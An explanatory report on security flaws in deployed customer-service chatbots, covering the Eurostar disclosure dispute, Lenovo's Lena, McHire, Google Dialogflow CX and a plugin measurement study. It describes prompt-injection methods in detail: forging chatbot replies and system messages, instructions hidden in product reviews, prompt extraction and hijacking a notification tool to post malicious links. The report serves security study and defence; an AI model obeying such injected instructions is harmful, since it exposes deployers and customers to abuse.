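The alleged blackmail accusation came during these exchanges. Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk*, a Dutch news report, gives the most specific version. Ken Munro, managing partner of Pen Test Partners, asked on LinkedIn for confirmation that Eurostar had received the reports, and the head of security replied that some people see this as extortion. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) describes the remark as suggesting that further attempts to draw attention to the flaws could be interpreted as blackmail. Both versions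 rely on the researchers' account. Donald answered that blackmail requires a threat and that his firm had made none.

Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025, 194 days after its first email, which Eurostar had by then acknowledged overlooking. Accounts differ on how much Eurostar had fixed. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but she also quotes Donald saying he didn't know whether Eurostar had "even fully fixed every issue". SiliconANGLE reports that Eurostar had addressed some of them. Donald may have seen that his original tests no longer worked without knowing whether Eurostar had fixed the underlying causes.

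A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that "no sensitive customer data was at risk" and that a customer login protects all data. The company described the chatbot as an experimental service and said it had promptly addressed any issues found in early testing. The researchers waited nearly a month for a human reply to their report, so "promptly" is hard to accept unless Eurostar counts from the day its staff first read it.

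The statement about customer data is more credible because it agrees with the researchers' findings. Donald wrote that prompt injection had not exposed anyone else's data. But a login doesn't protect what customers type into a public chat window, which could include a name, phone number or booking reference. The unverified IDs raised the question of whether that material was exposed, and neither side has published a test that answers it.

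### Whether the issues were vulnerabilities

Michael D'Angelo objected that most of what Pen Test Partners had published was not a vulnerability. He works on the open-source scanner Promptfoo, which he discloses at the start of his reply. People who make testing tools usually benefit from alarm about chatbots, so his objection goes against his most obvious interest. But automated tools may also take business from manual testers such as Pen Test Partners.

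According to D'Angelo, a vulnerability generally has to cross a security boundary, such as a login check or the separation between users, and the researcher has to demonstrate an impact, such as stolen data or an unauthorised action. By these criteria, he argues, the report describes expected model behaviour, some opportunities for hardening (making a system more secure without fixing a proven vulnerability) and one minor web bug.

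He makes a separate case for each issue:

- **Guardrail bypass:** Getting past the filter of a public help chatbot that has no tools only allows someone to steer the model with different text. Any language model allows that.
- **Exposed system prompt:** Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their consumer chatbots. Knowing Eurostar's prompt gave an attacker no new power.
- **HTML injection:** This was a genuine bug that Eurostar should fix. But HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for companies, lists self-XSS as ineligible for a reward unless it affects other accounts.
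- **Unverified IDs:** An attack on another customer would require the system to store and replay chats in a particular way, and nobody showed that it did.

His conditions are useful, but the guardrail bypass meets them better than he allows. His list of security boundaries includes trust boundaries, and on any ordinary reading Donald crossed one. Eurostar's server was supposed to distinguish text it had approved from text made up in the browser, and Donald got it to accept made-up text as approved.

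The bypass scores much lower on impact. No customer lost data and no booking changed. The most likely victim was Eurostar itself, since a stranger could have used the model for unrelated work at the company's expense or published a screenshot of the chatbot being offensive. An auditor could reasonably rate the impact as low.

Exposing the prompt crossed a security boundary only if Eurostar was relying on the prompt staying secret. In Donald's demonstration, the HTML injection affected only one person's browser.

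D'Angelo's demand for demonstrated impact is least fair when applied to the finding about IDs. He acknowledges that testing access to other users would have been outside the permitted scope. A researcher who follows the rules may therefore be unable to produce the proof he asks for, and the lack of it is very weak evidence about whether the attack would have worked. A commissioned tester, or Eurostar itself, could find out by opening two conversations and trying to load one from the other.

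D'Angelo is right about the severity of what Donald demonstrated, and Donald largely agrees, having written that the issues "weren't desperately serious". D'Angelo also endorses the recommended fixes. They still disagree about whether a company should be publicly associated with "vulnerabilities" when nobody has shown harm to a customer. City AM's headline that the chatbot "left customers exposed" overstates the evidence.

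### The argument from functions added later

Donald answers that the risk is greater once a chatbot can reach personal data or accounts. The same weaknesses could do serious damage in a chatbot that handled bookings, loyalty accounts or disrupted journeys.

This is a good reason to fix the message handling early, because the developers who add a booking tool may not recheck the code underneath it, particularly if an earlier test caused no trouble. But it doesn't make the flaw more severe today. Any system might be given more power later, so counting that possibility would make every weakness critical. An auditor could instead rate the finding for the chatbot as it stands. To show the client when to test again, the auditor could also list the changes that would make the flaw worse: a connection to bookings, saved or shared chats, or a hand-over to staff.

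Eurostar has since moved a little in this direction with a different product, an app inside ChatGPT. Travolution's *Eurostar is full steam ahead* reports that the app lets travellers choose a train and check fares, then sends them to eurostar.com to book and pay. Keeping payment on the ordinary website limits what an attacker could gain by manipulating the conversation. The company says it plans to add features gradually.

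Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti earned over $50,000 from companies in a few weekends by reporting flaws in customer-service chatbots (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*). Some of these chatbots could email a customer a copy of the conversation but did not properly check who was asking. An attacker could have made a company send a phishing email to a stranger from its trusted address. To prevent this, the server should send transcripts only to an address the customer has confirmed, and ordinary code rather than the model should write the covering message.

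Sharing conversations is another such convenience. In October 2026, OpenAI fixed a ChatGPT flaw that let a malicious shared link run code in a signed-in user's session and read private conversations, according to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026). The flaw let one user attack another, which Donald did not demonstrate at Eurostar.

### Lenovo's chatbot and the hand-over to staff

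Researchers tested Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, in 2025. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and customers who weren't satisfied with its answers could ask for a human agent.

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a user could attack Lenovo's support agents through its chatbot. As at Eurostar, the user could get the chatbot to write an answer containing active web code. Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history. When the user asked for a human agent, the agent opened the conversation and the code ran in the agent's browser. As in Quarkslab's attack on an administrator, the code could then steal the session cookie, which in this case gave access to the support system.

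The web flaw in Lena closely resembles the one in Eurostar's chatbot, but it crossed from a customer to a member of staff. Lena would meet D'Angelo's conditions, because he says that code running in an agent's console would have made the Eurostar report a real vulnerability. The case also supports Donald's argument, because the only important addition was an ordinary feature that many support chatbots have.

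Cybernews reports that the flaw exposed active session cookies, including those of support agents. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, likewise reports that the researchers could hijack the agents' live sessions. Cybernews says an attacker could log in with a stolen cookie and read customers' chats, but does not report doing either. It adds that an attacker might also run system commands and install backdoors, which its researchers did not attempt. That claim is much weaker, since a script in a web page can't normally control the computer it runs on without another flaw.

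Lenovo confirmed the cross-site scripting flaw, said it had taken corrective action and thanked the researchers. It didn't say in its statement whether anyone else had used the flaw.

Cybernews partly blames the model's tendency to try to please users. A model that always refused to write the code would have stopped this attack, but Lenovo couldn't buy such a model, and its website would still have accepted whatever the model wrote without checking it. Lenovo could fix the fault in its ordinary software by making its server clean the chatbot's answers before saving them and making the agents' page clean them again before displaying them. Cybernews also recommends a strict content security policy.

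Audits can easily miss the page that human agents use, because customers never see it and it may belong to another supplier. A tester with only a customer account could put a harmless marker in an answer and ask to be transferred to an agent, but would need the client's help to see what appeared on the agent's screen.

### The hiring chatbot used by McDonald's

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees used a recruitment site called McHire. Its chatbot Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collected applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gave them a personality test. In June 2025, the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry took an interest in Olivia after reading complaints on Reddit about its nonsensical answers.

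*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes a failed attempt at prompt injection against the chatbot Olivia, which seemed to be restricted to a list of prepared responses. The researchers then looked at the sign-in page for restaurant owners, which had a separate link for Paradox.ai's staff. The staff login accepted "123456" as both the username and the password.

This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai. They had not yet found any real applicant's data. They applied for a job at the test restaurant to see an application from the employer's side, and noticed that the server fetched each applicant's record by number. When they requested a different number, the server returned another applicant's name, email address, phone number and application history, along with a token that would have let them log in as that applicant.

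The server had checked that they were logged in but not that the applicant had applied to their restaurant. Communications of the ACM calls a flaw that lets people reach information by altering an ID an insecure direct object reference. usd found the same missing check on a platform for building assistants, and the fix is the same. There was also no good reason to send an employer a token for logging in as an applicant, and removing it would have reduced the damage.

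The researchers estimated that more than 64 million applicants were exposed. Their own test application was numbered about 64,185,742, and they concluded that the lower numbers belonged to earlier applicants. They did not download that many records. The total could include test entries and repeat applicants, so it is better treated as a count of records than of people.

In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox.ai said that the researchers had viewed and downloaded five chats containing candidates' information, that no data had leaked online and that, according to its records, no other outsider had used the test account. The company's count is compatible with the figure of 64 million, which is roughly how many records someone could have reached.

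But the assurance covers only access through the test account. Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have retrieved the same data. That would include staff at ordinary restaurants, who wouldn't have needed the weak password. To rule out earlier misuse, Paradox.ai would have to check whether any account had requested data about applicants to restaurants it had no connection with. The statement Krebs quotes doesn't mention such a check.

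Carroll and Curry couldn't find a published contact for reporting flaws, so they emailed whomever they could find at both companies on the evening of 30 June. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed it had resolved both issues about 28 hours after the first message. Eurostar took far longer to reply, although it had a published disclosure programme.

Both flaws, the password and the missing permission check, were outside the model, so a chatbot that followed its instructions perfectly would still have had them. An audit limited to conversations with Olivia might have found no problems, since the chatbot resisted the one attack the researchers tried on it.

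Paradox.ai's own auditors also missed the problem. The company said its annual penetration tests had not caught the test account, which had been idle since 2019. In February 2019 the company announced that it had passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Paradox.ai told Krebs that its contractors did not have to meet its internal standards at that time but now do. Checking the scope of each test against a list of every account and sign-in page would have given the testers a better chance of noticing an unused one.

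Paradox.ai called the weak password an isolated incident. Krebs found reasons to doubt this in data that malware stole from a Paradox.ai developer's computer in June 2025. The data included passwords, many of them weak or reused, for the accounts of several large clients. Paradox.ai said that few of them were still valid. The theft was a different problem from the one Carroll and Curry reported, and it doesn't show that anyone used those passwords to reach applicants' data.

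### Google's chatbot service

Paradox.ai could repair McHire itself because it had built the site. Companies that build chatbots on a cloud service may depend on a supplier for parts they can't inspect. In November 2025, the security company Varonis reported a serious flaw in one of these services, Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies use for customer support, banking and healthcare chatbots.

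Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) traces the flaw to Code Blocks, a feature that lets developers add their own code to a chatbot, for example to check what a customer has typed. Google runs this code on its own machines, and all the chatbots in the same Google Cloud project (a customer's grouping of related services) shared one environment for it. The added code could alter the program that ran every chatbot's code in that environment, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Varonis found no real isolation between the chatbots.

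Suppose a bank has one chatbot for branch opening hours and another for card payments, both in the same project and using Code Blocks. The bank lets a contractor edit only the first. The contractor could have used that permission to take over the second, read its customers' conversations and make it display a fake login request. The request would have looked to customers like the chatbot's own message, although the model hadn't written it.

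The attack that Varonis describes required permission to edit at least one chatbot. An ordinary customer typing into the chat window couldn't have carried it out, but a dishonest employee or someone with a developer's stolen login could have. That makes it less likely than an attack open to anyone, but considerably more damaging if it succeeds.

Varonis also found that the same environment could send data to the internet even when the customer had set up Google's controls to prevent this, and that it exposed login credentials for one of Google's own service accounts. The account had few privileges, so Varonis presents the exposure mainly as a danger if Google ever gave the account more privileges.

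Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June, about seven months after the report. Google needed to separate customers' code from the program that ran it, and one chatbot's code from another's. Deployers couldn't do this because only Google controlled the environment, but they could restrict who was allowed to edit any chatbot and put sensitive chatbots in separate projects.

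Varonis tested in its own Google Cloud environment, so it could demonstrate the whole attack without affecting anyone's customers. That demonstration meets both of D'Angelo's conditions, even though there is no known victim. Donald couldn't do the same with Eurostar's chatbot because he couldn't set up a private copy of it.

A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*). Varonis also knew of no attacks before the fix. This is limited reassurance because Google's logs did not record the tampering, which Varonis considered nearly impossible to detect. An attacker could also have restored the chatbot's visible settings afterwards. The logs did record edits to chatbots, so a deployer that still has them can look for changes made by an unfamiliar person or at an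 odd hour.

A Google spokesperson told Axios that customers needed to take no action, but Varonis writes that both companies recommend reviewing past edits. The spokesperson probably meant that customers didn't have to install anything to receive the fix. It was still worth checking whether someone had used the flaw before June.

The flaw was a failure to isolate customers' code on a shared machine, and any cloud service that runs such code could have it. The attack didn't depend on a mistake by the language model, so a safety evaluation of the model would not have found the flaw. Varonis, which sells data security products, however, presents the case as a lesson about the risks of AI.

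## How common the flaws are: measurements across many websites

Eurostar's server trusted a conversation history that the customer's browser could rewrite. One case can't show how many other companies make the same mistake, and the percentages from testing firms cover only their own clients. Kaya and colleagues got closer to an answer by studying plugins, because a flaw in a plugin's code affects every website that installs it.

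### From a web archive to working chatbots

The team searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for ChatGPT chatbots and got 116 results. They dropped plugins that had fewer than 50 installations, didn't use a language model or used one only to write content, wouldn't run on their test site, or couldn't draw on a site's own material. That left seven plugins. They found ten commercial plugins through search engines and blog posts that compared products. They left out three more, on about 300 sites, because the makers offered no free or short-term subscription for testing. The paper identifies the 17 plugins only by number.

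Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. The researchers looked for these markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that covered 38.3 million domains. They found them on 10,417 sites, about one domain in 3,700.

A marker doesn't prove that a chatbot works, so the team visited a random sample of 200 of the sites in September 2024. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 displayed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. If the sample is typical, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot, give or take 700. The study's other site totals also count installed plugins, so they overstate the number of chatbots an attacker could talk to.

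Most of the failures were among the WordPress plugins, where site owners manage their own accounts with the model provider. Of the 69 WordPress chatbots that the team could see, 30 didn't answer. Only 7 of the 93 commercial ones failed.

### What the plugins left unprotected

The researchers installed all 17 plugins on their own site, added product pages copied from well-known shops, and watched the traffic between browser and server. Eight plugins took the conversation history from the browser without checking it. Seven of these accepted both forged system messages and forged chatbot replies, while the eighth accepted only forged replies. None of the eight showed the forgeries in the site owner's dashboard, although for three of them the owner could have found the messages in the model provider's logs.

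About 8,000 of the 10,417 sites used one of these eight plugins. Two plugins account for roughly 6,400 of those sites, so the total reflects the choices of two plugin makers more than those of individual site owners.

Fifteen of the 17 plugins could copy a website's text into the chatbot's document collection, and none of the 15 separated the owner's text from text that visitors had posted. The safest label for retrieved text is the tool role, because model providers train their models to give it the least authority. Only one plugin used the tool role, through OpenAI's own search feature. Seven labelled the text as system messages, four as the chatbot's replies and three as the user's messages. The seven that used system messages made the same mistake as the platform in usd's tests that added uploaded PDFs to its system prompt.

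To find out how often reviews actually reached a chatbot, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted customer reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. When the researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about particular reviews, 13 answered with specific details.

The 13% figure comes from a sample of 100 shops that use one particular plugin, and the true share among such shops could be from about 7% to 21%. The figure is probably too low, since the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. However, a chatbot that can read a review won't necessarily obey an instruction hidden in it. The 13 shops lacked a barrier, but the study doesn't show that anyone had attacked them.

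Some of the flaws were simpler. Four plugins sent the system prompt to the visitor's browser in plain text. Another plugin, used on more than 130 sites, contacted OpenAI directly from the browser, which exposed the site owner's API key to every visitor. Some live chatbots revealed email addresses or details of earlier customer-service conversations, because site owners had loaded this material into them and the plugins didn't filter out personal data.

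### What real system prompts contained

Before building their experiments, Kaya and colleagues sent forged messages to live chatbots on 300 websites to learn what instructions the chatbots had. They chose sites that used the most popular plugin, whose maker ran a bug bounty. Each request included the team's contact details and a way to opt out.

Asking directly for the system prompt worked on 1% of the chatbots. A forged system message worked on 56% and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. Altogether, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompts. The researchers couldn't compare these with the originals, so they counted an extraction as successful if the answer had at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. The chatbots might have invented some of these prompts, but probably not many, because 76% of the extracted prompts closely matched a published template and 31% were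 exact copies.

The contents of the prompts were mostly harmless, typically a name for the chatbot, the company's address or a preferred tone that the owner had added. This fits Michael D'Angelo's argument about Eurostar that reading a prompt often gives an attacker no new power. The jump from 1% to over 50% should worry a deployer more, because the same forgery could override other instructions. About 97% of the prompts included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's job, so nearly all these sites had a limit that an attacker could try to break.

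### What forged history changed

For the experiments, the team built a local copy of the plugins' main functions and filled it with 35 product pages from a water bottle shop. They tested 11 models: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro).

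The team gave each model three system prompts in turn. The loose prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent and did little to rule out unrelated work. The strict prompt forbade tasks outside the chatbot's role. The third added an explicit ban on writing code. The team based the first two on templates it had found on 36% and 33% of the sites whose prompts it extracted.

The simulated attacker had three goals: to obtain the system prompt, to make the chatbot write a computer program, and to misuse a tool that posted notifications to the company's internal chat. The coding task represented any unrelated work that the deployer would end up paying for. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a real example, a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot into a back end for coding software. In the tool attack, the chatbot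 was allowed to announce certain topics in one channel, and the attacker tried to make it post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company could read.

The researchers ran each combination ten times. These are the average success rates across all 11 models:

| System prompt | Coding, ordinary user message | Coding, forged chatbot reply | Tool misuse, ordinary user message | Tool misuse, forged chatbot reply |
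| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose | 10% | 59% | 37% | 48% |
| Strict | 0% | 38% | 38% | 67% |
| Strict, with a ban on coding | 0% | 15% | 37% | 71% |

Forged system messages were even more effective, producing code in 98% of runs with the loose prompt, 62% with the strict one and 24% with the ban. These rates cover only the five OpenAI models, because the others don't accept extra system messages mid-conversation.

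Kaya and colleagues report that attempts to get chatbots to do unauthorised tasks, such as coding, succeeded 25–100% of the time with broken role boundaries and 0–25% of the time with intact ones. The higher range closely matches the results for forged system messages. The lower range is a cautious estimate, because ordinary user messages produced code in at most 10% of runs on average. The paper's text gives about 20% for the loose prompt, which doesn't match its own table. Neither range covers tool misuse, which succeeded in more than a third of runs even with intact role boundaries.

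The paper also reports that forging the history made unintended behaviour three to eight times as likely. The multiple varies widely by goal. Across the three system prompts combined, a forged chatbot reply succeeded about 11 times as often as an ordinary message at getting the chatbot to write code, about four times as often at extracting the prompt, and 1.7 times as often at misusing the tool. The coding figure is uncertain because ordinary messages produced code in 11 of 330 runs, all 11 with Gemini models. The multiple for tool misuse is small because the attack already worked well without forgery.

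### Why strict prompts didn't protect the tool

A strict prompt stopped the model from writing code because it gave the model a simple rule to apply. Programming is plainly not a sales agent's job, and an explicit ban removes any remaining doubt.

Sending a notification was part of the chatbot's job, and the attacker changed only which channel it used and what it posted there. A rule against unrelated work doesn't cover that. The tool's instructions were in a separate block of the system prompt, which the stricter versions of the prompt left unchanged.

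With forged replies, tool misuse rose from 48% to 71% as the prompt became stricter. The paper doesn't explain why. Most of the initial rise, from 48% to 67%, comes from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which never misused the tool under the loose prompt but did so in 7 and 10 of their ten runs, respectively, under the strict one. Two models and one wording of the attack are too little evidence to conclude that strict prompts generally make tools less safe, but they do show that a deployer can't assume strict prompts make tools safer.

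When the team rewrote the tool's instructions to forbid changes to the channel and topics, attack success fell by 40–75%. This change is worthwhile and takes almost no effort, but it still depends on the model following the instructions. The programme committee that accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that nobody had tested the proposed defences against attackers who adapt to them.

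Ordinary code could protect this tool better. The deployer knows in advance which channel the notifications should go to, so the software can fix the channel and let the model choose only from a list of approved topics. The model would then have no way to post the link, however an attacker worded the request.

### Instructions hidden in a review

A second set of experiments tested indirect injection. The attacker posted a product review containing an instruction, and a customer later asked the chatbot about that product. The attack succeeded if the chatbot searched the web for a rival brand and showed the customer the resulting links.

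The attack's success again depended on how the plugin labelled the retrieved text. When the software put the retrieved review under the tool role, the attack succeeded in 6–13% of runs on average, depending on the system prompt. When it added the review to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins do, the rate was 32–41%. Marking the start and end of the retrieved text with tags helped in some arrangements and hardly at all in others.

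Newer models weren't reliably safer. With the review added to the loose system prompt, the attack never succeeded against GPT-4o, but it succeeded in all ten runs against o4-mini and in nine against Claude Sonnet 4. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following any instruction in the system prompt, including one from a stranger that the plugin has put there. If so, upgrading the model could make an insecure plugin more dangerous.

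Filtering reviews out before they reach the chatbot avoids the problem. The team built a tool that uses a language model to find the parts of a page where visitors can post. It found the right parts on ten shopping sites and wrongly flagged one other, and it cost about five cents a page. The trial was small, but the approach is sensible because most shops could leave reviews out of the chatbot's collection without losing much.

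### Which plugin makers fixed their products

The researchers reported the unverified histories to all eight plugin makers in October 2024. Four replied within three days.

| Flaw | Makers' response |
| --- | --- |
| Unverified conversation history (eight plugins) | One fixed it; one added a warning to its logs but still accepted forgeries; the other six had taken no action |
| Visitors' text mixed with the owner's (reported to the two most popular plugins) | Neither had acted |
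| System prompt visible in the browser (four plugins) | One fixed it promptly; the paper reports no other fixes |
| API key sent to the browser (one plugin) | Partly fixed, even after a second notice |

Only one of the eight plugins was fixed, but it was the most popular one. By December 2024 its maker had moved the conversation history to its own server and introduced stricter prompts, which forbade coding. In April 2025 the eight plugins were on about 13,300 sites, and the fixed one was on 7,600 of them, so the fix protected more than half of the sites. The other 5,700 or so still had a plugin that accepted forged messages. The company could make the change on its own server because the plugin's messages already passed through it. A WordPress plugin runs on each customer's server, so site owners would also have to install an update.

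The maker of the second most popular plugin explained that some of its customers' workflows depend on changing messages. The plugin could still reject a history that a visitor had edited if it allowed only code on the server to make such changes.

The missing check on the conversation history had gone unnoticed for nearly two years despite ordinary security scrutiny. The two most popular WordPress plugins in the study each had more than ten entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, mostly for familiar web flaws.

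*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a paper on protecting conversation histories, cites the eight plugins as if all of them still accepted forgeries, despite the repair. It also reports that no standard test compares the available defences under the same conditions, so deployers can't look up which one blocks more forgeries or rejects fewer genuine conversations.

### How far the results apply

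The results come from cheap plugins whose buyers mostly kept the default settings. Kaya and colleagues assume that enterprise platforms have fewer of these flaws, which is reasonable but untested. Eurostar's custom-built chatbot also had one of them.

The observations about plugins should stay accurate longer than the experimental results, because plugins change only when their makers update them. Providers have since replaced the 11 models with newer ones, so the success rates are historical. With only ten runs per combination, the rates are also imprecise. A model that resisted all ten attacks could still fail up to 26% of the time. The team had picked the most effective of five wordings for each attack, so the rates are higher than a random attempt would achieve but perhaps lower than a persistent attacker could.

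A simulation can also differ from the product that customers use. A model's test results through a provider's programming interface may not hold in the finished chatbot, as the title of *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) indicates. The study tested live chatbots and sent no more than 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening them. It warns that providers' terms may forbid such automated testing, which could help explain why researchers so often test copies.

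No later study seems to have repeated the plugin survey. Several have measured other groups of chatbots.

Two studies tested custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) extracted the system prompt from 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that over 98.8% of 10,000 were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Basic attempts succeeded against 77.5% of those whose creators had added defences. These rates are far above the 1% that a plain request achieved on website chatbots, but the two studies used prompts designed to extract instructions. A determined user would probably be able to obtain a chatbot's prompt on any platform.

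Chat pages, like many other web pages, can contain tracking scripts from advertising and analytics companies, which can leak conversation data without any attack. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examined 20 popular chatbots and found that 15 shared conversation addresses or identifiers with outside companies. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found 21 chat platforms that leaked conversation titles to trackers and nine that leaked users' exact words. The scripts collect a page's title and description on any website, but on a chat platform those can contain a summary of what the user asked. Both studies looked at general chat services. A shop's chat box may leak less because it usually doesn't change the page title. An auditor can check by watching where the browser sends data during a test conversation.

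Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for planted instructions instead of vulnerable chatbots. They confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the instances were in code that browsers don't display. The scrapers in the plugin study mostly collected visible text, so they would probably have missed many of these, though they could still pick up text that a page's styling hides from readers. For a shop, the overall rate matters less than whether strangers can post on the pages its chatbot reads.

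### What exists for enterprise chatbots

There seems to be no equivalent of the plugin study for large companies' chatbots. The closest is Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, in which the security firm located tens of thousands of chatbots built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The researchers found a Fortune 500 company's confidential document in one of them. But some of the chatbots counted may require a login, and Zenity Labs cautions that public access isn't necessarily a vulnerability, since many companies want strangers to use their chatbots. Calculating a rate of flaws would require knowing which chatbots their owners meant to keep private. Microsoft has since made a login the default for new Copilot Studio chatbots.

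Microsoft (2026) describes ten misconfigurations that it repeatedly sees in chatbots built this way, including missing logins, excessive privileges and sharing with too many people. SRLabs and usd found similar problems in commissioned tests, which suggests that large organisations make the same mistakes. However, a list of common mistakes doesn't measure what share of chatbots has them.

*I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* (Leal, 2026) reports tests of 24 models that a researcher at TELUS Digital set up as bank assistants. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 1% to over 64%. The differences in failure rate are useful to a bank choosing a model. The tests didn't include any bank's own chatbot, so the results don't reflect the logins, permission checks and filters that a real bank might have added or forgotten to add.

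## What incident records add

Surveys of plugins and commissioned tests count weaknesses, many of which nobody will ever exploit. Incident records are meant to cover things that have already gone wrong. OWASP used such records to help rank the risks in the 2026 edition of its Top 10, whereas earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' votes.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final score and the incidents one-quarter.

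OWASP (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents" in its announcement. The exact counts come from Steve Wilson, the list's founder, and from trade articles about the document, which agree with each other.

The 1,075 discarded records, about one in seven, were probably not a random selection. A report that a chatbot leaked a customer's address is hard to classify by cause if it doesn't explain how the leak happened. Records of attacks through planted documents may be especially likely to be discarded, because the victim often sees only the result.

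The project leads limited incident data to a quarter of the score because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn practitioners' judgment, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). That was still enough to change a category's rank where the incident data differed sharply from practitioners' judgment.

The published accounts give the weights but not the formula, and another reasonable formula with the same weights could have produced a different number one. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, whose vote and incident ranks matched, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. OWASP therefore probably combined scores rather than ranks, which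 would let a category with a big enough lead in the vote stay first.

### Where votes and incidents disagreed

| Category | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes compared with incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agreed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreed that it belonged higher |
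| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Voters had become more worried about cost |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Other categories overtook it |

The other four categories each slipped one place.

Excessive agency has the best support, from both practitioners and incidents. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces when the list began, but that by 2026 many could use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. A shop whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours has little reason to follow the new ranking of excessive agency.

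The drop in improper output handling's ranking is easier to misread. OWASP widened the category, which now includes pages that automatically load images or other outside content named in a chatbot's answer. Quarkslab had described how an attacker could steal patient data that way. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, said the category "dropped because everything above it got more urgent". It was still the second most common type of AI finding in Cobalt's tests, and researchers exploited it to reach Lenovo's support staff. Cleaning a chatbot's answers before displaying them is also easier than most fixes for prompt injection, so a deployer that worked down the list in order would leave an easy repair until last.

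Misinformation has the widest gap. Mend.io, which sells software security tools, argues that voters think mainly about attackers, while the most expensive failures on record had no attacker. The published accounts support the claim about voters better than the claim about expense, because they describe how often each category appears in the records, not what the incidents cost. The gap is still a good reason to check an audit's scope, since an audit limited to security in SRLabs' narrow sense would leave misinformation largely untested.

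### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

OWASP's explanation that strong defences keep successful injections out of public databases may be true of companies with large security teams, but it doesn't fit well with what testers find elsewhere. Prompt injection was the most common AI finding in Cobalt's 2026 figures. Most of the plugin makers that Kaya and colleagues warned had done nothing about forged conversation histories. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Invicti repeats OWASP's explanation but also says that instructions hidden in images, audio or video are a mostly undefended route of attack.

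A more modest version of the explanation is more plausible. Injection may often succeed but achieve little, because many chatbots have no access to private data or powerful tools. If the attacker only gets harmless text, nobody files a report. The low count would then reflect how little the chatbots can do, whether or not anyone had limited them on purpose.

OWASP's interpretations of the incident data can each be defended, but together they mean that the data could raise a risk's ranking much more easily than lower it. A high count would have confirmed prompt injection's first place, and OWASP treats the low count as compatible with first place too. For misinformation, where incidents exceeded the voters' expectations, OWASP takes the incidents at face value.

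Under-reporting is another possible explanation, but it would have to affect injection more than other problems, because equal under-reporting would leave the ranking unchanged. Suppose that 5,000 injections succeed in a year and 1,000 wrong answers cause harm. If 2% of the injections and 20% of the wrong answers reach a public database, it will contain 100 injections and 200 wrong answers, so injection will look half as common as harmful wrong answers when it is actually five times as common.

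Uneven reporting of this kind is plausible, because a customer who acts on a wrong answer knows about it and may complain publicly, while an attacker who extracts a chatbot's instructions has no reason to mention it. The deployer often has no duty to report the extraction either. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes that duty as not aimed at such cases.

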